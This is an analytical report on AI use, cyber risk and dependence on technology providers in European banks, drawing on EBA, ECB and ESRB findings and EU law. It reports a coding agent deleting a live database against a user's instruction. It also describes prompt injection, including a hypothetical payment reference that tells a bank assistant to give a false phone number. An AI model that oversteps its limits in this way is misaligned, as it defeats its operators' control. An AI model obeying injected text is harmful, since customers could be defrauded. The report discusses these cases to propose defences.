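The last figure comes from The Brussels Times' *Europe's banks bet on AI, but regulators warn of mounting risks* (2026), which did not name the survey behind it. The rows cover different banks and questions, so they can't give a growth rate. The starting point is also uncertain, because the EBA also wrote that only about a third of banks used general-purpose AI in at least one area in 2024. But these models have clearly spread quickly, at least among large banks.

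Cambridge Judge Business School's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) surveyed financial firms worldwide and found that 74% used AI for customer support, 58% for fraud detection and 54% for modelling credit risk. Fewer established firms used it for customer support (67%) than newer financial technology companies (82%). In Europe, *AI's impact on banking* (Singh, Schupbach and colleagues, 2025) reported that banks' uses of AI, including credit scoring, increased strongly between 2023 and 2024.

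The ECB's president, Christine Lagarde, said in autumn 2026 that most current uses of AI in finance involved limited autonomy, according to The Brussels Times. She cited a survey in which only 5% of asset managers gave AI autonomous or semi-autonomous authority over investment recommendations or trades. Asset managers aren't banks, but the figure suggests that the widespread use of AI in finance hasn't yet led firms to delegate many decisions to it.

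### A customer-service assistant

Suppose a bank adds a chat assistant to its app. When a customer asks a question, the bank's software sends a language model the question, the bank's instructions and relevant passages from its documents. The simplest assistant can only answer from public documents. A more capable one can look up the customer's transactions, and a still more capable one can block a card, change an address or prepare a payment.

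Even the simplest assistant can give false information, because language models sometimes produce invented facts that sound certain. The EBA noted that banks are accountable to consumers for such errors, even if another company built the model. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about a discount. The sum was only a few hundred dollars, but an assistant can repeat the same mistake to everyone who asks. If it misstated a fee to 20,000 borrowers and the bank had to pay each €100, the mistake would cost €2 million. The bank can reduce this risk by having the assistant copy fees and legal terms from approved text, and by retesting its answers to common questions after every change.

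An assistant that can look up accounts could also reveal one customer's data to another. If it can open any account and only its instructions restrict which ones it opens, a persistent user may get it to open another customer's. A much safer design gives the assistant access only to the logged-in customer's account, so the database refuses requests for any other account regardless of the model's output.

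The hardest problem is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the model reads. A fraudster could send a customer one cent with a payment reference containing an instruction to give out a false phone number for the bank. When the customer later asks the assistant about recent payments, the model reads the reference and may follow the instruction. Known filters catch some of these instructions, but none catches them all.

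The bank therefore has to limit what a manipulated assistant can do. It can require the customer to confirm every payment on a separate screen that shows the amount and the payee. That would not stop the assistant from showing the false phone number, so the bank could also allow it to display only numbers from an approved list.

Attackers may be able to steal data through an AI tool without deceiving its model. In August 2025, thieves stole access keys from Drift, an AI chat tool that companies put on their websites, and used them to copy data from its customers' sales databases. Google estimated that the theft might have affected more than 700 organisations. Keys that open only a few records and expire quickly would limit the damage from a theft like this.

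### Coding and security tools with access to internal systems

The EBA lists programming among banks' main uses of general-purpose AI and agents. A simple coding assistant only suggests lines of code for a programmer to accept, while a coding agent can read the bank's programs, run commands and install outside software. The agent often works with the credentials of the programmer who started it, so it can reach whatever that person can, which may include customer data or a live payment system.

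In July 2025, a coding agent from the US company Replit deleted a live database after a user told it not to make changes. Replit responded by separating test databases from live ones. That separation is also the most important control for a bank, because withholding the password to a live system from an agent protects the system much better than telling the agent to leave it alone.

Coding agents are also exposed to prompt injection, since they read documentation and error reports written by outsiders. In the same month as the Replit accident, an attacker put instructions to delete files and cloud resources into an official release of Amazon's coding assistant. Amazon reported no damage to its customers. A bank can reduce this risk by running the agent in an isolated environment that can reach only approved websites, and by checking new versions before programmers install them.

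If another company runs the model, the agent may send that company passwords stored in the code or details of how the bank detects fraud. Running a model on the bank's own computers avoids this, but the EBA found that many banks might lack the skills and resources to do so.

Banks normally have a second person review a change to an important program before it goes live. If an AI tool triples the amount of new code and the number of reviewers stays the same, reviewers have a third as much time for each line. The bank may save money on programming but have to spend some of it on review.

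Access of this kind also lets AI test the bank's defences, which is a large benefit. A security tool can read a program, suggest a possible flaw and try to exploit it on an isolated copy. If the attack works, staff know the flaw is real and can fix it, then repeat the attack to check the fix. The EBA acknowledged this benefit in its November report. In July the ECB asked large banks to strengthen AI-enabled monitoring and detection, according to Euronews' *ECB tells Europe's biggest banks to prepare for AI-powered cyber threats* (2026).

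A security tool needs to read a great deal to be useful, and its results are sensitive because an attacker could use a list of flaws that the bank hasn't corrected yet. The bank should store this list separately and let few people see it. The tool rarely needs permission to change anything, so the bank can give it read-only access to live systems and run trial attacks only on a copy of them.

Banks already use most of these controls for employees, so extending them to AI costs less than it might seem. For example, a new call-centre worker can't open every account or approve a large payment alone. But a language model may follow a strange instruction in a payment reference that a worker would usually ignore.

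### What has gone wrong at banks so far

The accidents described above happened outside banking. Two well-known disappointments with AI at banks in 2025 involved poor service. Commonwealth Bank of Australia introduced an AI voice bot and decided to cut 45 customer-service jobs, but reversed the decision because the staff union said that calls were rising rather than falling. Klarna, a Swedish payments company with a banking licence, started hiring people for customer service again after its chief executive said that the focus on cost had lowered quality. Both companies had expected too much of AI, but neither case involved a large loss or a leak of customer data.

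The EBA cited no documented loss when it listed these risks in June, so the case for them rests mostly on reasoning about what could happen. That reasoning is sound, but it doesn't show that banks' own AI already causes major losses. The public record would probably miss many failures, because a bank that finds its assistant has misquoted a fee can refund customers without saying why, and supervisors keep incident reports confidential.

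The EBA's *Risk Assessment Questionnaire* (2026) asked banks in spring which types of technology incident AI made them more vulnerable to, but the question is poorly suited to measuring the risk from banks' own AI. One possible answer was disruption from a malfunctioning AI system, including prompt injection. Another combined data theft by attackers who use AI with the manipulation of a bank's own models, so a bank that chose it could have meant either. Banks could answer "information not available", but they had no option to say that AI had not made them more vulnerable.

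The same questionnaire covered cyberattacks in the second half of 2025, so the 56% of banks that reported no serious attack were probably describing that period, not the first half of 2026.

### The ECB's study of AI adoption

The ECB published *Financial stability implications of AI adoption in the financial industry* (Weistroffer, 2026) on 18 November 2026, the day before the EBA's autumn report came out. According to EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026), the study found that AI could help banks assess borrowers and detect suspicious activity. It also identified risks from unreliable models, cyberattacks, privacy breaches and dependence on outside providers.

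Its main point about stability was that banks can share a risk even when they use AI for different tasks. If one bank's chatbot and another's document checker use the same underlying model, a flaw in that model could affect both.

Banks that use the same AI model are more likely to have failures at the same time, and the financial system can cope much better with one failure at a time. Suppose each of ten banks has a 5% chance of a serious AI failure in a given year. If the failures are independent, at least one bank will have a failure in about 40% of years, but five or more will in only about one year in 16,000. If all ten use the same model and their failures always coincide, all ten will have a failure in 5% of years. The average number of failures is the same in both cases. Real banks are somewhere in between, because they add their own data and controls to the models they buy.

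Banks using similar models could also make similar decisions even when the models work correctly. According to The Brussels Times, the ESRB's scientific advisers warned that firms relying on similar models might react to a shock in the same way and reinforce price movements. Banks with similar credit models might also stop lending to the same kinds of company in a recession.

The study also covered banks' exposure to AI through their customers. Even a bank that used no AI could lose money on a loan to a software company whose customers switch to AI. This would be a credit loss rather than an operational one.

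The evidence on adoption is much less specific to banks than these arguments. In 2025 about one in five EU companies used some form of AI, an increase of roughly 6.5 points on the year before, but that figure covers businesses in general. The study also cited Anthropic's data on its Claude.ai service, where automation rose from 27% of task-oriented interactions in January 2025 to 39% in August. This suggests people are delegating more work to AI, but the users of one chat service may behave very differently from a bank. The study is more useful for explaining how AI could cause problems than for estimating how likely they are. It called for better data on AI use and stronger oversight of critical providers.

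### Which rules apply to a bank's AI

DORA, which also covers AI systems, requires banks to limit each user and program to the access it needs and to test changes before they go live. Testing changes is difficult when an outside company runs the model, because an update can suddenly alter an AI assistant's answers. The bank can ask the supplier to keep a fixed version available, or repeat its own tests after each update.

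The EU's AI Act adds requirements that depend on what a system is for:

| Rule | Main effect on banks | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | Controls on access, changes, testing and incidents | 17 January 2025 |
| AI Act: banned practices | No harmful manipulation or social scoring | 2 February 2025 |
| AI Act: transparency | Customers must be able to tell that a chatbot is AI | 2 August 2026 |
| Revised Consumer Credit Directive | Human review of automated credit assessments | 20 November 2026 |
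| AI Act: high-risk uses | Strict requirements for scoring individuals' credit | 2 December 2027 |

The high-risk category includes systems that assess whether a person is creditworthy, but not systems that assess companies or detect financial fraud. A bank that builds its own scoring system must manage the system's risks, check the training data for bias, keep records, and make the system accurate, secure and possible for people to oversee. A bank that buys a system has fewer duties, but it must still assess how the system could affect customers' fundamental rights and assign competent people to oversee it.

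These requirements were due to apply from 2 August 2026, the date the EBA gave for full application of the Act. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the Council agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring. Companies had complained that the technical standards they needed to comply were not ready.

The delay matters less for borrowers because other laws already protect them. The EU's data protection law restricts fully automated decisions with serious effects on people, and in 2023 the EU's highest court ruled that a credit score can be such a decision if lenders rely heavily on it. The revised Consumer Credit Directive also gives people the right to an explanation and a human review when a lender uses automated processing to assess them for consumer credit.

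The postponement makes even less difference to the assistant and the coding tool, because neither would normally count as high-risk. The AI Act requires the bank to make clear that the assistant is a machine, but it sets no specific limit on what a coding agent may access inside the bank. Supervisors who want to restrict that access have to rely mainly on DORA.

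## Dependence on a few technology providers

A bank can carefully control its AI systems, payment software, email and customer records and still lose them if the company that hosts them has a failure. In November the EBA warned that reliance on the main IT providers could create channels for a disruption to spread to many institutions. There are at least three such channels, and a defence against one may not protect against another.

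### How one failure reaches many banks

The most obvious way for one attack to disrupt many banks is through a provider they all use directly. In July 2024, ransomware hit C-Edge Technologies, which runs systems for small banks in India, and the national payment network disconnected the company to protect the rest of the network. Customers of nearly 300 banks could not make some electronic payments for about a day.

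Providers also depend on one another. In June 2025 an error at Google Cloud disrupted Cloudflare, a company that speeds up and protects websites, because one of Cloudflare's storage services relied on Google. Cloudflare's customers could therefore lose services because of an error at Google, even if they had no contract with Google. A bank may not notice this kind of indirect dependence until a service fails.

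Banks can also depend on the same software, even when they run it on entirely separate computers. The faulty CrowdStrike update of July 2024 crashed about 8.5 million Windows machines, by Microsoft's estimate. A second cloud provider would not have helped a bank that ran CrowdStrike's software on both. Attackers can also use software updates, as they did in 2017 when they spread NotPetya, a destructive program, through an update to Ukrainian accounting software. The ECB counts NotPetya among the few real examples of a major cyber crisis, and it found that no cyber incident has yet become systemic in the euro area banking system, according to EconoTimes' *ECB Warns Cyber Incidents at Tech Providers Could Hit Euro Area Banks* (2026).

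That record is less reassuring than it seems. The table compares ten banks that each have their own provider with ten that share one, assuming that every provider has a 2% chance of a day-long outage in a given year and that separate providers fail independently.

| In one year | Ten separate providers | One shared provider |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of banks that lose service | 0.2 | 0.2 |
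| Chance that at least one bank loses service | 18% | 2% |
| Chance that all ten lose service | practically zero | 2% |

As with a shared AI model, the average number of failures stays the same, but they happen at the same time. Banks that share a provider have more years without an outage, and an 82% chance of getting through a decade without one. A long quiet period is therefore to be expected even if the risk of a joint failure is quite high.

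A joint failure is also likely to do more than ten times the damage of a single one. When one bank's cards stop working, its customers can often pay with another bank's card. If all the cards fail together, shops lose sales, and companies waiting for a payment may be unable to make their own.

### The Amazon outage of October 2025

On 20 October 2025 Amazon Web Services (AWS), the largest cloud company, had a failure at its data centres in northern Virginia that lasted about 15 hours. The failure began with DynamoDB, a database service that many other AWS services use. Programs find DynamoDB through the domain name system (DNS), which turns a name into the numerical address of a computer.

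Amazon updates these addresses automatically, with several copies of the same program working in parallel. One copy was running unusually slowly and replaced a new list of addresses with an old one. Another copy, which was deleting old lists, then deleted the one that had just come into use. This left DynamoDB's name with no address, so other programs couldn't find its computers, which were still working. The automatic system could not repair the empty entry, so engineers had to do it by hand.

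| Time in Brussels | Event |
|---|---|
| 08:48 | DynamoDB's addresses disappear |
| 11:25 | Engineers restore them |
| 22:50 | Customers can start new virtual servers normally again |
| About midnight | Amazon reports that all services are working normally |

The original fault lasted less than three hours, and most of the delay came afterwards. While DynamoDB was unreachable, the system that starts virtual servers lost contact with many of the physical machines it manages. When DynamoDB came back, the system tried to reconnect to all of them at once and became overloaded. Engineers had to slow incoming requests before it could catch up.

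In Britain, some customers of Lloyds Bank, Halifax and Bank of Scotland had trouble using online services. The US payment app Venmo and the crypto exchange Coinbase also had problems. A fault in Virginia could affect customers elsewhere partly because some of Amazon's worldwide functions, such as changes to users' access rights, depended on systems there, so even a company that kept all its data in Europe could lose them.

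The outage came from a flaw in Amazon's own software, not an attack, so it is evidence of how much depends on one company but not of what hackers or their AI tools can do. An attack of the same size could well be worse, because the attacker might also steal data, destroy backups or strike again during the recovery.

### How dependent banks are

In the spring questionnaire, about 80% of banks said their dependence on ICT providers outside the EU and EEA was a risk or challenge. Payment services came second, at about 60%. According to the EBA, most of the banks that named ICT providers had at least partly addressed the problem, but this could mean anything from a new contract clause to a complete second system.

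The question asked about where providers are based, which is a separate problem from how few there are. Ten banks using ten different American providers would all have reason to be concerned about location, although no single outage would affect them all. The EBA was concerned that a provider's location might limit how well banks and supervisors can monitor it and respond to problems.

Estimates of how many incidents start at an outside company vary widely. Nearly a third of major incidents across the EU financial sector did in 2025. The ECB put the share at about one in five for cyber incidents affecting euro area banks, EconoTimes reported. Denis Beau of the Banque de France told a Paris conference in December that 60% of major incidents in France are connected with external providers, according to První zprávy's *Evropské banky v zajetí amerických technologií. Pomůže regulace?* (2026).

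Much of the difference probably comes from definitions. Beau included incidents with only an indirect connection to a provider, which raises the figure. PayTechLaw's *Digital Resilience in Reality* points out that the EU-wide share also counts technology companies in the same group as the financial firm. A savings bank whose group runs its own data centre can therefore be counted even if it doesn't depend on any large technology company.

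None of these shares measures concentration, because an incident at a small local supplier counts as much as one at Microsoft. Testing the EBA's claim would require data on how many banks use each provider for important services and how long they could manage without it. Financial firms' registers of ICT contracts contain much of this data, but the authorities have published only the names of the providers they consider critical.

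### What AI adds

Banks that want the most capable AI models have only a few developers to choose from, most of them American. These developers need enormous computing power and rent much of it from cloud companies that banks already use. The cloud companies also offer AI models to their customers. Anthropic's, for example, are available through Amazon, Google and Microsoft. A bank that keeps its customer records with Microsoft and gets its AI model there too could lose access to both at once.

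According to Paperjam's *La BCE alerte sur la dépendance aux géants de l'IA*, in November the ECB described this concentration among a few American suppliers. It advised financial firms to map their dependence on AI and cloud companies and to prepare fallbacks with other providers and in other regions.

A backup AI service can fail along with the main one if both rely on the same supplier. On 18 November 2025 Cloudflare had a worldwide outage after an internal file grew too large for its software to handle. The ChatGPT and Claude websites both became hard to reach, although competing companies run them, so neither would have been a reliable backup for the other. Getting the same model through two clouds protects a bank against a failure at one of them, but not against a flaw in the model or its developer's decision to withdraw it.

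A provider's service can also be cut off for political reasons. In June, a US export control order made Anthropic disable Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and no technical backup at the same company could have replaced them.

For now, most banks could probably manage for a day without generative AI, because staff can answer customers' questions and programmers can write code themselves. An outage would be harder to manage, and more like a payment system failure, if banks cut the staff who could do the work without AI or let AI agents run processes that no employee understands.

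### How the EU oversees the 19 critical providers

In November 2025 the EBA, EIOPA and ESMA designated 19 critical ICT providers under DORA. The authorities started from the registers of contracts, then assessed each provider's importance to the financial system, its role in firms' critical functions and how easily firms could replace it. Providers could object before the final decision, according to ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025).

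ESMA's *List of designated CTPPs* (2025) includes cloud companies, data centre operators such as Equinix, telecoms companies such as Orange, and the financial data company Bloomberg. At least ten of the 19 companies on the list belong to American groups. Five have their headquarters in the EU: Accenture, Capgemini, Deutsche Telekom, Orange and SAP.

Each provider must name a legal entity as its contact point for the overseers and pay an annual fee, as RegTech Analyst's *Who are critical ICT third-party providers under DORA?* explains. Teams drawn from several authorities then examine the provider and can recommend changes, for example to how it updates its software or uses subcontractors. The provider has 60 days to say it will follow a recommendation or explain why it won't.

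The fine for refusing information or an inspection can reach 1% of the company's average daily worldwide turnover for each day of refusal, for up to six months. For a company with €100 billion in annual turnover, the maximum would be:

€100 billion ÷ 365 × 1% × 182 days ≈ €500 million

That is half a percent of the company's yearly turnover, probably enough to make a provider hand over documents. But there is no fine for rejecting a recommendation, so a provider might reject one to avoid an expensive redesign of its systems. The overseers can then publish the refusal. Ordering banks to leave is the last resort, but it isn't a very credible threat against the largest cloud providers, because a sudden departure could harm the banks more than the outage it was meant to prevent. The overseers' real influence probably comes from expert criticism and from providers' wish to keep financial customers.

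The overseers have even less reach outside the EU. Clancy and Pielichata (2026) reported in *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* that control over cloud providers could remain limited even though the list includes some EU subsidiaries. For example, it names Microsoft's Irish subsidiary, but IBM's American parent company. Under DORA, banks can keep using a critical provider from outside the EU only if it sets up an EU subsidiary within a year of designation. This gives the overseers a company within their jurisdiction, but the relevant engineers and systems may be in the US. The overseers can inspect premises there only if the provider consents and US authorities do not object.

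The list also leaves out the providers behind the incidents that have most affected capital markets, according to A-Team Insight. Cloudflare is missing, though it had an outage on the day the authorities published the list. A provider that is small overall can still be essential to one market. ION, a software company that is also missing, suffered a ransomware attack on its derivatives business in early 2023 that forced some banks and brokers to process trades by hand.

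No specialist AI developer is on the list either. At the Paris conference on 2 December 2026, officials indicated such companies would probably meet the criteria in future, according to Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026). Marc Andries, the joint oversight director for DORA, said AI companies had shown interest in joining the framework, but there was no timetable. PYMNTS's *AI Providers Could Face Direct EU Financial Oversight* (2026) also reported that this could eventually happen.

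Designation under DORA would let overseers examine how a provider manages its own technology risks. They could ask Anthropic or OpenAI how it tests updates or how quickly it could restore a service to banks. Designation would not cover whether criminals can use the provider's models to find software flaws.

### What the first year of oversight produced

The public results are mostly organisational. During 2025 the authorities set up the bodies that coordinate oversight and wrote their methods, according to GRC Report's *EU Supervisors Spotlight Digital Risk & Cyber Resilience as Financial System Evolves*. They also put into operation a framework for coordinating the response to a cyber incident that threatens the whole financial system, and tested it in exercises. In January 2026 they signed a cooperation agreement with the British authorities, Business Quarter reported. The agreement is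 useful because banks in London and Frankfurt rely on many of the same providers.

Press accounts of the Paris conference mentioned no fine and no change that a provider had made because of the oversight. DORA provides for publicity mainly when a provider refuses to cooperate, and a successful recommendation may never become public, so outsiders can't yet tell whether the oversight has made any provider more reliable. A short public summary of the most common weaknesses, without company names, would help banks as well as critics.

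### Several providers, exit plans and European suppliers

Using a second provider is the most direct protection against an outage at the first. Alexander (2026), in *EU clearing houses pressured to diversify cloud vendors*, reported that regulators and risk managers see technology concentration as a barrier to resilience. A clearing house stands between the buyer and the seller in a trade, so its failure could disrupt many banks at once. The case for a second provider is therefore stronger for a clearing house than for a typical small bank.

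Using two clouds is expensive because they are not interchangeable. A bank has to adapt its programs to both, keep the data identical and train staff on each. It may also have to give up features that only one provider offers. The extra complexity can also cause failures, particularly when the bank switches from one provider to the other.

If a provider is unavailable for 0.1% of the year, a bank that relies on it alone loses service for almost nine hours. With two such providers that fail independently and a perfect switch between them, the bank would lose service for only about half a minute a year. If the switch fails one time in ten, this rises to about 53 minutes. Almost all the remaining downtime then comes from failed switches, so the bank would gain more from practising the switch than from adding a third provider.

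Running a service in several regions of the same cloud is cheaper than running it with several providers. It would have helped with much of the Amazon outage, which started in one region. It helps less against an error that the provider copies to all regions at once, as happened at Google in June 2025.

DORA requires banks to have exit plans for important services. These plans help if a provider goes bankrupt, raises its prices sharply or loses the right to serve the bank, but not during a 15-hour outage, because moving a bank's main systems can take years. Another EU law, the Data Act, has required cloud companies to make switching easier since September 2025 and will ban switching charges from January 2027. Those charges are usually small compared with the cost of rewriting and testing the software.

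An exit plan that works for one bank may also fail if all banks need to switch providers at once. Other providers would have limited spare capacity, and a limited number of specialists know how to move a bank's systems.

European suppliers would reduce the risk that a foreign government cuts off a service. This has happened to at least one bank. Amsterdam Trade Bank, a Dutch bank with a Russian owner, went bankrupt in April 2022 after the US and Britain imposed sanctions and suppliers, including Microsoft, stopped serving it. Its finances were apparently sound. The case shows that a modern bank can't survive for long without its software, but it is weak evidence of how likely an ordinary bank is to be cut off, because few European banks have a sanctioned owner.

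American companies have responded by offering clouds that they operate separately within Europe. These clouds should keep running if a data centre in Virginia fails, but they offer weaker protection against a legal order, because US law can require an American company to hand over data it controls abroad.

European ownership doesn't make a provider more reliable in other respects. In March 2021 a fire destroyed a data centre of the French company OVHcloud in Strasbourg, and some customers permanently lost data. European providers are also much smaller. Synergy Research Group, a market research company, estimated in 2025 that they had about 15% of the European cloud market. If most banks moved to the two or three largest, they would depend on a few European companies instead of a few American ones, and the European companies have less spare capacity and offer fewer AI models. Switching to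 European suppliers is therefore most justified for services that a bank could not do without in a political crisis, and is unlikely to reduce concentration in general.

### Whether large providers are safer

Banks moved to large providers for good reasons. A cloud company can employ thousands of security specialists and install a fix across all its data centres, while a small bank may struggle to fill a few such posts. According to EconoTimes, the ECB noted that large providers may also have privileged access to the most advanced AI models and the expertise to use them to protect their customers. Google and Microsoft, for instance, were among the first to get Claude Mythos Preview.

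Large providers can still have poor security. In 2023 Chinese hackers used a stolen Microsoft key to read the email of senior US officials, and a US government review board concluded that Microsoft could have prevented it. Clancy's report of poor patching by big technology companies also suggests that banks shouldn't assume their suppliers are skilled at security. A criminal or hostile state would gain far more from a successful attack on a large provider than from one on a single bank, so the provider has to withstand much more determined attackers.

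Suppose that the large provider is safer all the same. Whether the ten banks in the earlier example should share it depends on how much safer it is and how fast the damage grows when banks fail together. If the damage were simply proportional to the number of banks, any improvement on the 2% risk would make sharing worthwhile. If it grew with the square of that number, so that two banks failing together did four times as much damage as one and ten did 100 times as much, the expected damage per year would be:

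Ten separate providers, each with a 2% risk: 10 × 0.02 × 0.98 + 0.2² ≈ 0.24

One shared provider with a 2% risk: 0.02 × 100 = 2

The shared provider would need a risk of about 0.24% to match the separate ones, which would make it about eight times as reliable. A large cloud company could plausibly be that much safer than a small bank's own server room, but probably not that much safer than a large bank's well-run data centre. Nobody knows how fast the damage grows, and the rate depends on how long the outage lasts.

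The calculation also explains why banks and supervisors can reasonably disagree. A bank compares its own risk with and without the provider, and often finds its risk is lower with the provider. It doesn't bear the extra cost to the economy when its competitors fail on the same day, so it has too little reason to pay for an alternative.

A bank can keep a basic version of its most urgent services, such as card payments, cash withdrawals and account balances, on systems that share as little as possible with the main ones. This is more sensible than duplicating everything, which would lose much of the benefit of using large providers. Less urgent systems, such as marketing software, can be down for a day. To choose the right backup, the bank needs to know what both systems depend on, so the ECB's advice to map supply chains matters. EconoTimes reported that the ECB also recommended joint contingency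 planning and regular tests, and suggested that public preparations for a severe incident could include people holding enough cash.

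## What supervisors have asked banks to do

On 7 July 2026 Claudia Buch, who chairs the ECB's Supervisory Board, wrote to the chief executives of the roughly 110 banks that the ECB supervises directly. She gave them until 31 October to submit a plan for defending against AI-assisted cyberattacks. The order also covered the European units of JPMorganChase, Goldman Sachs, Citi and Morgan Stanley (Pape 2026, *ECB tells banks*).

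### The ECB's letter of 7 July

Buch's *Addressing AI-enabled cybersecurity threats* (2026) says that AI has made banks' existing risks faster and larger rather than creating entirely new ones. She described this as a lasting change that does not depend on any single model. The first step was therefore to fix weaknesses that supervisors already knew about. Buch told banks to correct these without delay, including those from the ECB's 2024 cyber stress test, in which banks had to recover from a hypothetical attack that had damaged their main databases.

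Each plan had to set out what the bank would do, who would be responsible, what resources they would have and when they would finish. Buch gave priority to systems that face the internet, because an attacker can reach them from outside the bank. These include websites, cloud systems and the private connections that link a bank to its suppliers.

She also gave priority to third-party software and open-source components. The ECB wants banks to have a list of these components before the next severe flaw appears, because a bank can't repair a component it doesn't know it has. In December 2021, researchers disclosed a severe flaw in Log4j, a free program for recording events that developers had built into thousands of other products. Many companies needed weeks just to find out where they were using it.

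To fix flaws faster, banks have to prepare for more patches and employ enough people to install them. They need an emergency procedure for urgent changes and contracts that require their suppliers to work at a similar speed. Buch also wanted better monitoring, using AI tools where a bank has assessed their risks and people oversee them.

The longer-term measures are based on the assumption that some attackers will get in anyway. Banks should divide their networks so that an intruder in one part cannot easily reach another, replace software that its maker no longer supports, and practise responding to very fast attacks and the loss of a cloud provider.

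The theft from Crédit Mutuel Arkéa, which the ECB supervises as part of the wider Crédit Mutuel group, began on 1 November, the day after the deadline. The attackers apparently came in through a service provider, and connections to outside companies are on the ECB's list of things to minimise and watch. This suggests that the ECB chose sensible priorities. It doesn't show that the letter failed, because a plan only commits a bank to future work.

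The ECB also gave banks some relief, because the specialists who fix flaws often have to answer supervisors' questions too. It postponed its annual IT risk questionnaire from September 2026 to February 2027, and offered to consider case by case changes to inspections and to deadlines for less urgent repairs.

A&O Shearman's *ECB requires significant institutions to address AI-enabled cybersecurity threats* called the letter a material escalation of supervisory expectations. The escalation is mostly in the deadline and the demands on top management, because the underlying duties come from DORA. The letter is not a binding order, but the ECB can follow it with one and fine a bank that disobeys. In 2022, for example, it fined the Spanish bank ABANCA €3.1 million for knowingly reporting a cyber incident late.

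### What happened to the plans

The ECB was still reviewing the plans on 7 December, when Buch spoke at a conference in Paris, according to Data Governance Signal's *ECB reviews significant banks' action plans on cyber threats*. She said the ECB would share its findings and good practices with the industry. The banks also had to identify and rank their most important ICT assets, according to both Data Governance Signal and EconoTimes' *ECB Reviews Euro-Area Banks’ Plans for Frontier AI Cyber Risks* (2026).

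The ECB had not yet published its conclusions, so outsiders could not judge the quality of the plans. Comparing the banks' plans may be more useful than any single plan. If 60 banks all say they are waiting for the same software company, the ECB will learn that they share a problem, which each bank would otherwise have thought was its own.

The process is slow compared with the threat. Banks had 116 days to write their plans, and the review was still going on 37 days after the deadline. In those 153 days, a bank that takes 30 to 60 days to install a patch could have completed two to five full patching cycles. The delay would be serious if banks had waited for the ECB's comments before acting, but Buch had told them to take immediate measures.

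Others wanted the authorities to move faster. In early December, Clancy reported the call for "quick and dirty" answers and for action on poor patching by large technology companies. A quick answer could be a short list of widely used products that every bank should patch or disconnect that week. The authorities could send out the list before finishing their review, although a mistake in it would affect many banks at once.

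### Why the ESRB called the risk systemic

On the day of the ECB's letter, the ESRB published the warning it had adopted on 25 June. Its General Board had rated systemic cyber risk as "elevated" in March and "severe" in June, according to the ESRB's *Frontier AI models could strain cyber resilience in the financial system* (2026).

A successful attack on one bank usually harms only that bank. The ESRB argues that the financial system has stayed stable partly because successful attacks are rare and seldom overlap. Sophisticated attacks used to need scarce experts, so few groups could attempt several at once. If AI makes them easy to carry out, banks could suffer many at the same time, especially since they use much of the same software. The ESRB is most worried about payment and settlement systems because banks cannot easily switch to another one.

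The number of flaws could also overwhelm defenders. Banks normally assess each serious flaw individually and repair the most dangerous first. Suppose a bank's team can assess 40 flaws a week and normally receives 30. If it starts receiving 60, the backlog grows by 20 a week and passes 1,000 within a year. The team has to leave some flaws unrepaired, and attackers can sometimes combine several minor ones into a serious attack.

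The ESRB's *Warning on systemic cyber risks stemming from frontier artificial intelligence models* (2026) states that no fully effective framework for reducing these risks yet exists. It also describes three inequalities that AI makes worse: between attackers and defenders, between well-resourced and poorly resourced firms, and between Europe and the countries where the leading AI developers are based. Problems at a poorly defended firm can spread to others.

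In an accompanying note, the ESRB sketched three hypothetical scenarios, in order of severity:

| Scenario | Attackers | Main targets | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual loss of trust | Criminals who want money | Small and medium-sized banks, other financial firms, crypto companies | One bank has to go into resolution, several crypto companies go bankrupt, and customers of small banks move their deposits to larger ones |
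| Espionage | Foreign intelligence services | Large banks, central banks and supervisors | Services keep running, but spies have access to most large banks within three months and foreign competitors profit from the stolen information |
| Coordinated disruption | A hostile state | Payment, clearing and settlement systems | A simultaneous attack and disinformation campaign cause severe damage across the financial system |

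Important services stop across the system only in the third scenario. The ESRB attached no probabilities to the scenarios, so they are useful for planning exercises but not as forecasts. The espionage scenario is very hard to rule out, because the central banks in it notice more attacks but wrongly conclude that nobody has got in.

In all three scenarios, European institutions lack proper access to the most capable models. That assumption has become less accurate since Fable 5 returned to general use and ENISA received Mythos 5, so the scenarios probably understate what European defenders can now do. Those defenders could lose access again, though.

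### What legal force the warning has

The ESRB adopted its warning as "a warning of a general nature", without singling out a country or authority. The warning is not binding. The ESRB can also issue recommendations, which are stronger because the authorities that receive one must act on it or explain why they haven't.

In 2021 the ESRB recommended that EU authorities build a system to coordinate their response to a major cyber incident, and they did. A recommendation in 2026 could have set a deadline for national supervisors to write to smaller banks, as the ECB had written to large ones.

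The warning's influence comes mainly from the people who adopted it. Central bank governors and the heads of the European supervisory agencies sit on the ESRB's General Board, and national supervisors also attend its meetings. The warning refers to the ECB's letter and its October deadline, so the ESRB and the ECB evidently coordinated. The ESRB plans to reassess the risk every quarter and could take further action.

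### What a poor score means

The ECB's latest annual review, whose results Walker reported in November, suggests that most large banks began this work from a weak position. Assuming the review covered about 110 banks, around 100 had at least one cyber or ICT deficiency and around 80 received a poor score.

In these reviews the ECB scores each main type of risk from 1 (best) to 4 (worst). A poor score presumably means a 3 (medium-high risk) or a 4 (high risk). It does not mean the bank is about to fail. The score combines how much risk a bank's activities expose it to with how well the bank controls that risk, so a large bank with old systems and millions of online customers can score worse than a small, simple bank with equally good controls.

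Even so, size alone is unlikely to explain the scores, because supervisors also found deficiencies at nearly every bank. The scores are less useful for deciding which banks need attention most. Three-quarters of banks scored badly, so supervisors have to look at the individual findings to tell urgent problems from ordinary ones.

The ECB (2026) nevertheless kept capital requirements broadly stable for 2027. This is defensible, since extra capital would not repair a bank's software, and the money might do more good spent on engineers. But a higher requirement would put financial pressure on the bank's owners. Without that pressure, the ECB depends more on checking that banks make the repairs.

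The ECB's *Supervisory priorities 2027-29* (2026), published on 19 November, the same day as the EBA's warning, lists stronger operational resilience and ICT capabilities as one of two main priorities. The ECB will ask banks with serious unresolved shortcomings to fix them faster, according to its *Priorities & risks*. The other main priority is resilience to geopolitical and economic shocks, so supervisors will have to divide their time between technology, lending standards and capital.

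The technology priority also covers banks' ability to collect accurate risk figures from across their business and report them quickly. Many banks have struggled with this for years. This ability would matter in a cyberattack, when managers may need to know within hours which payments have failed and how much the bank owes and to whom.

The priorities guide the work of the ECB's supervisory team for each bank and feed into the following year's review. A bank that hasn't made a repair it promised in its October plan can therefore expect supervisors to raise it again in 2027.

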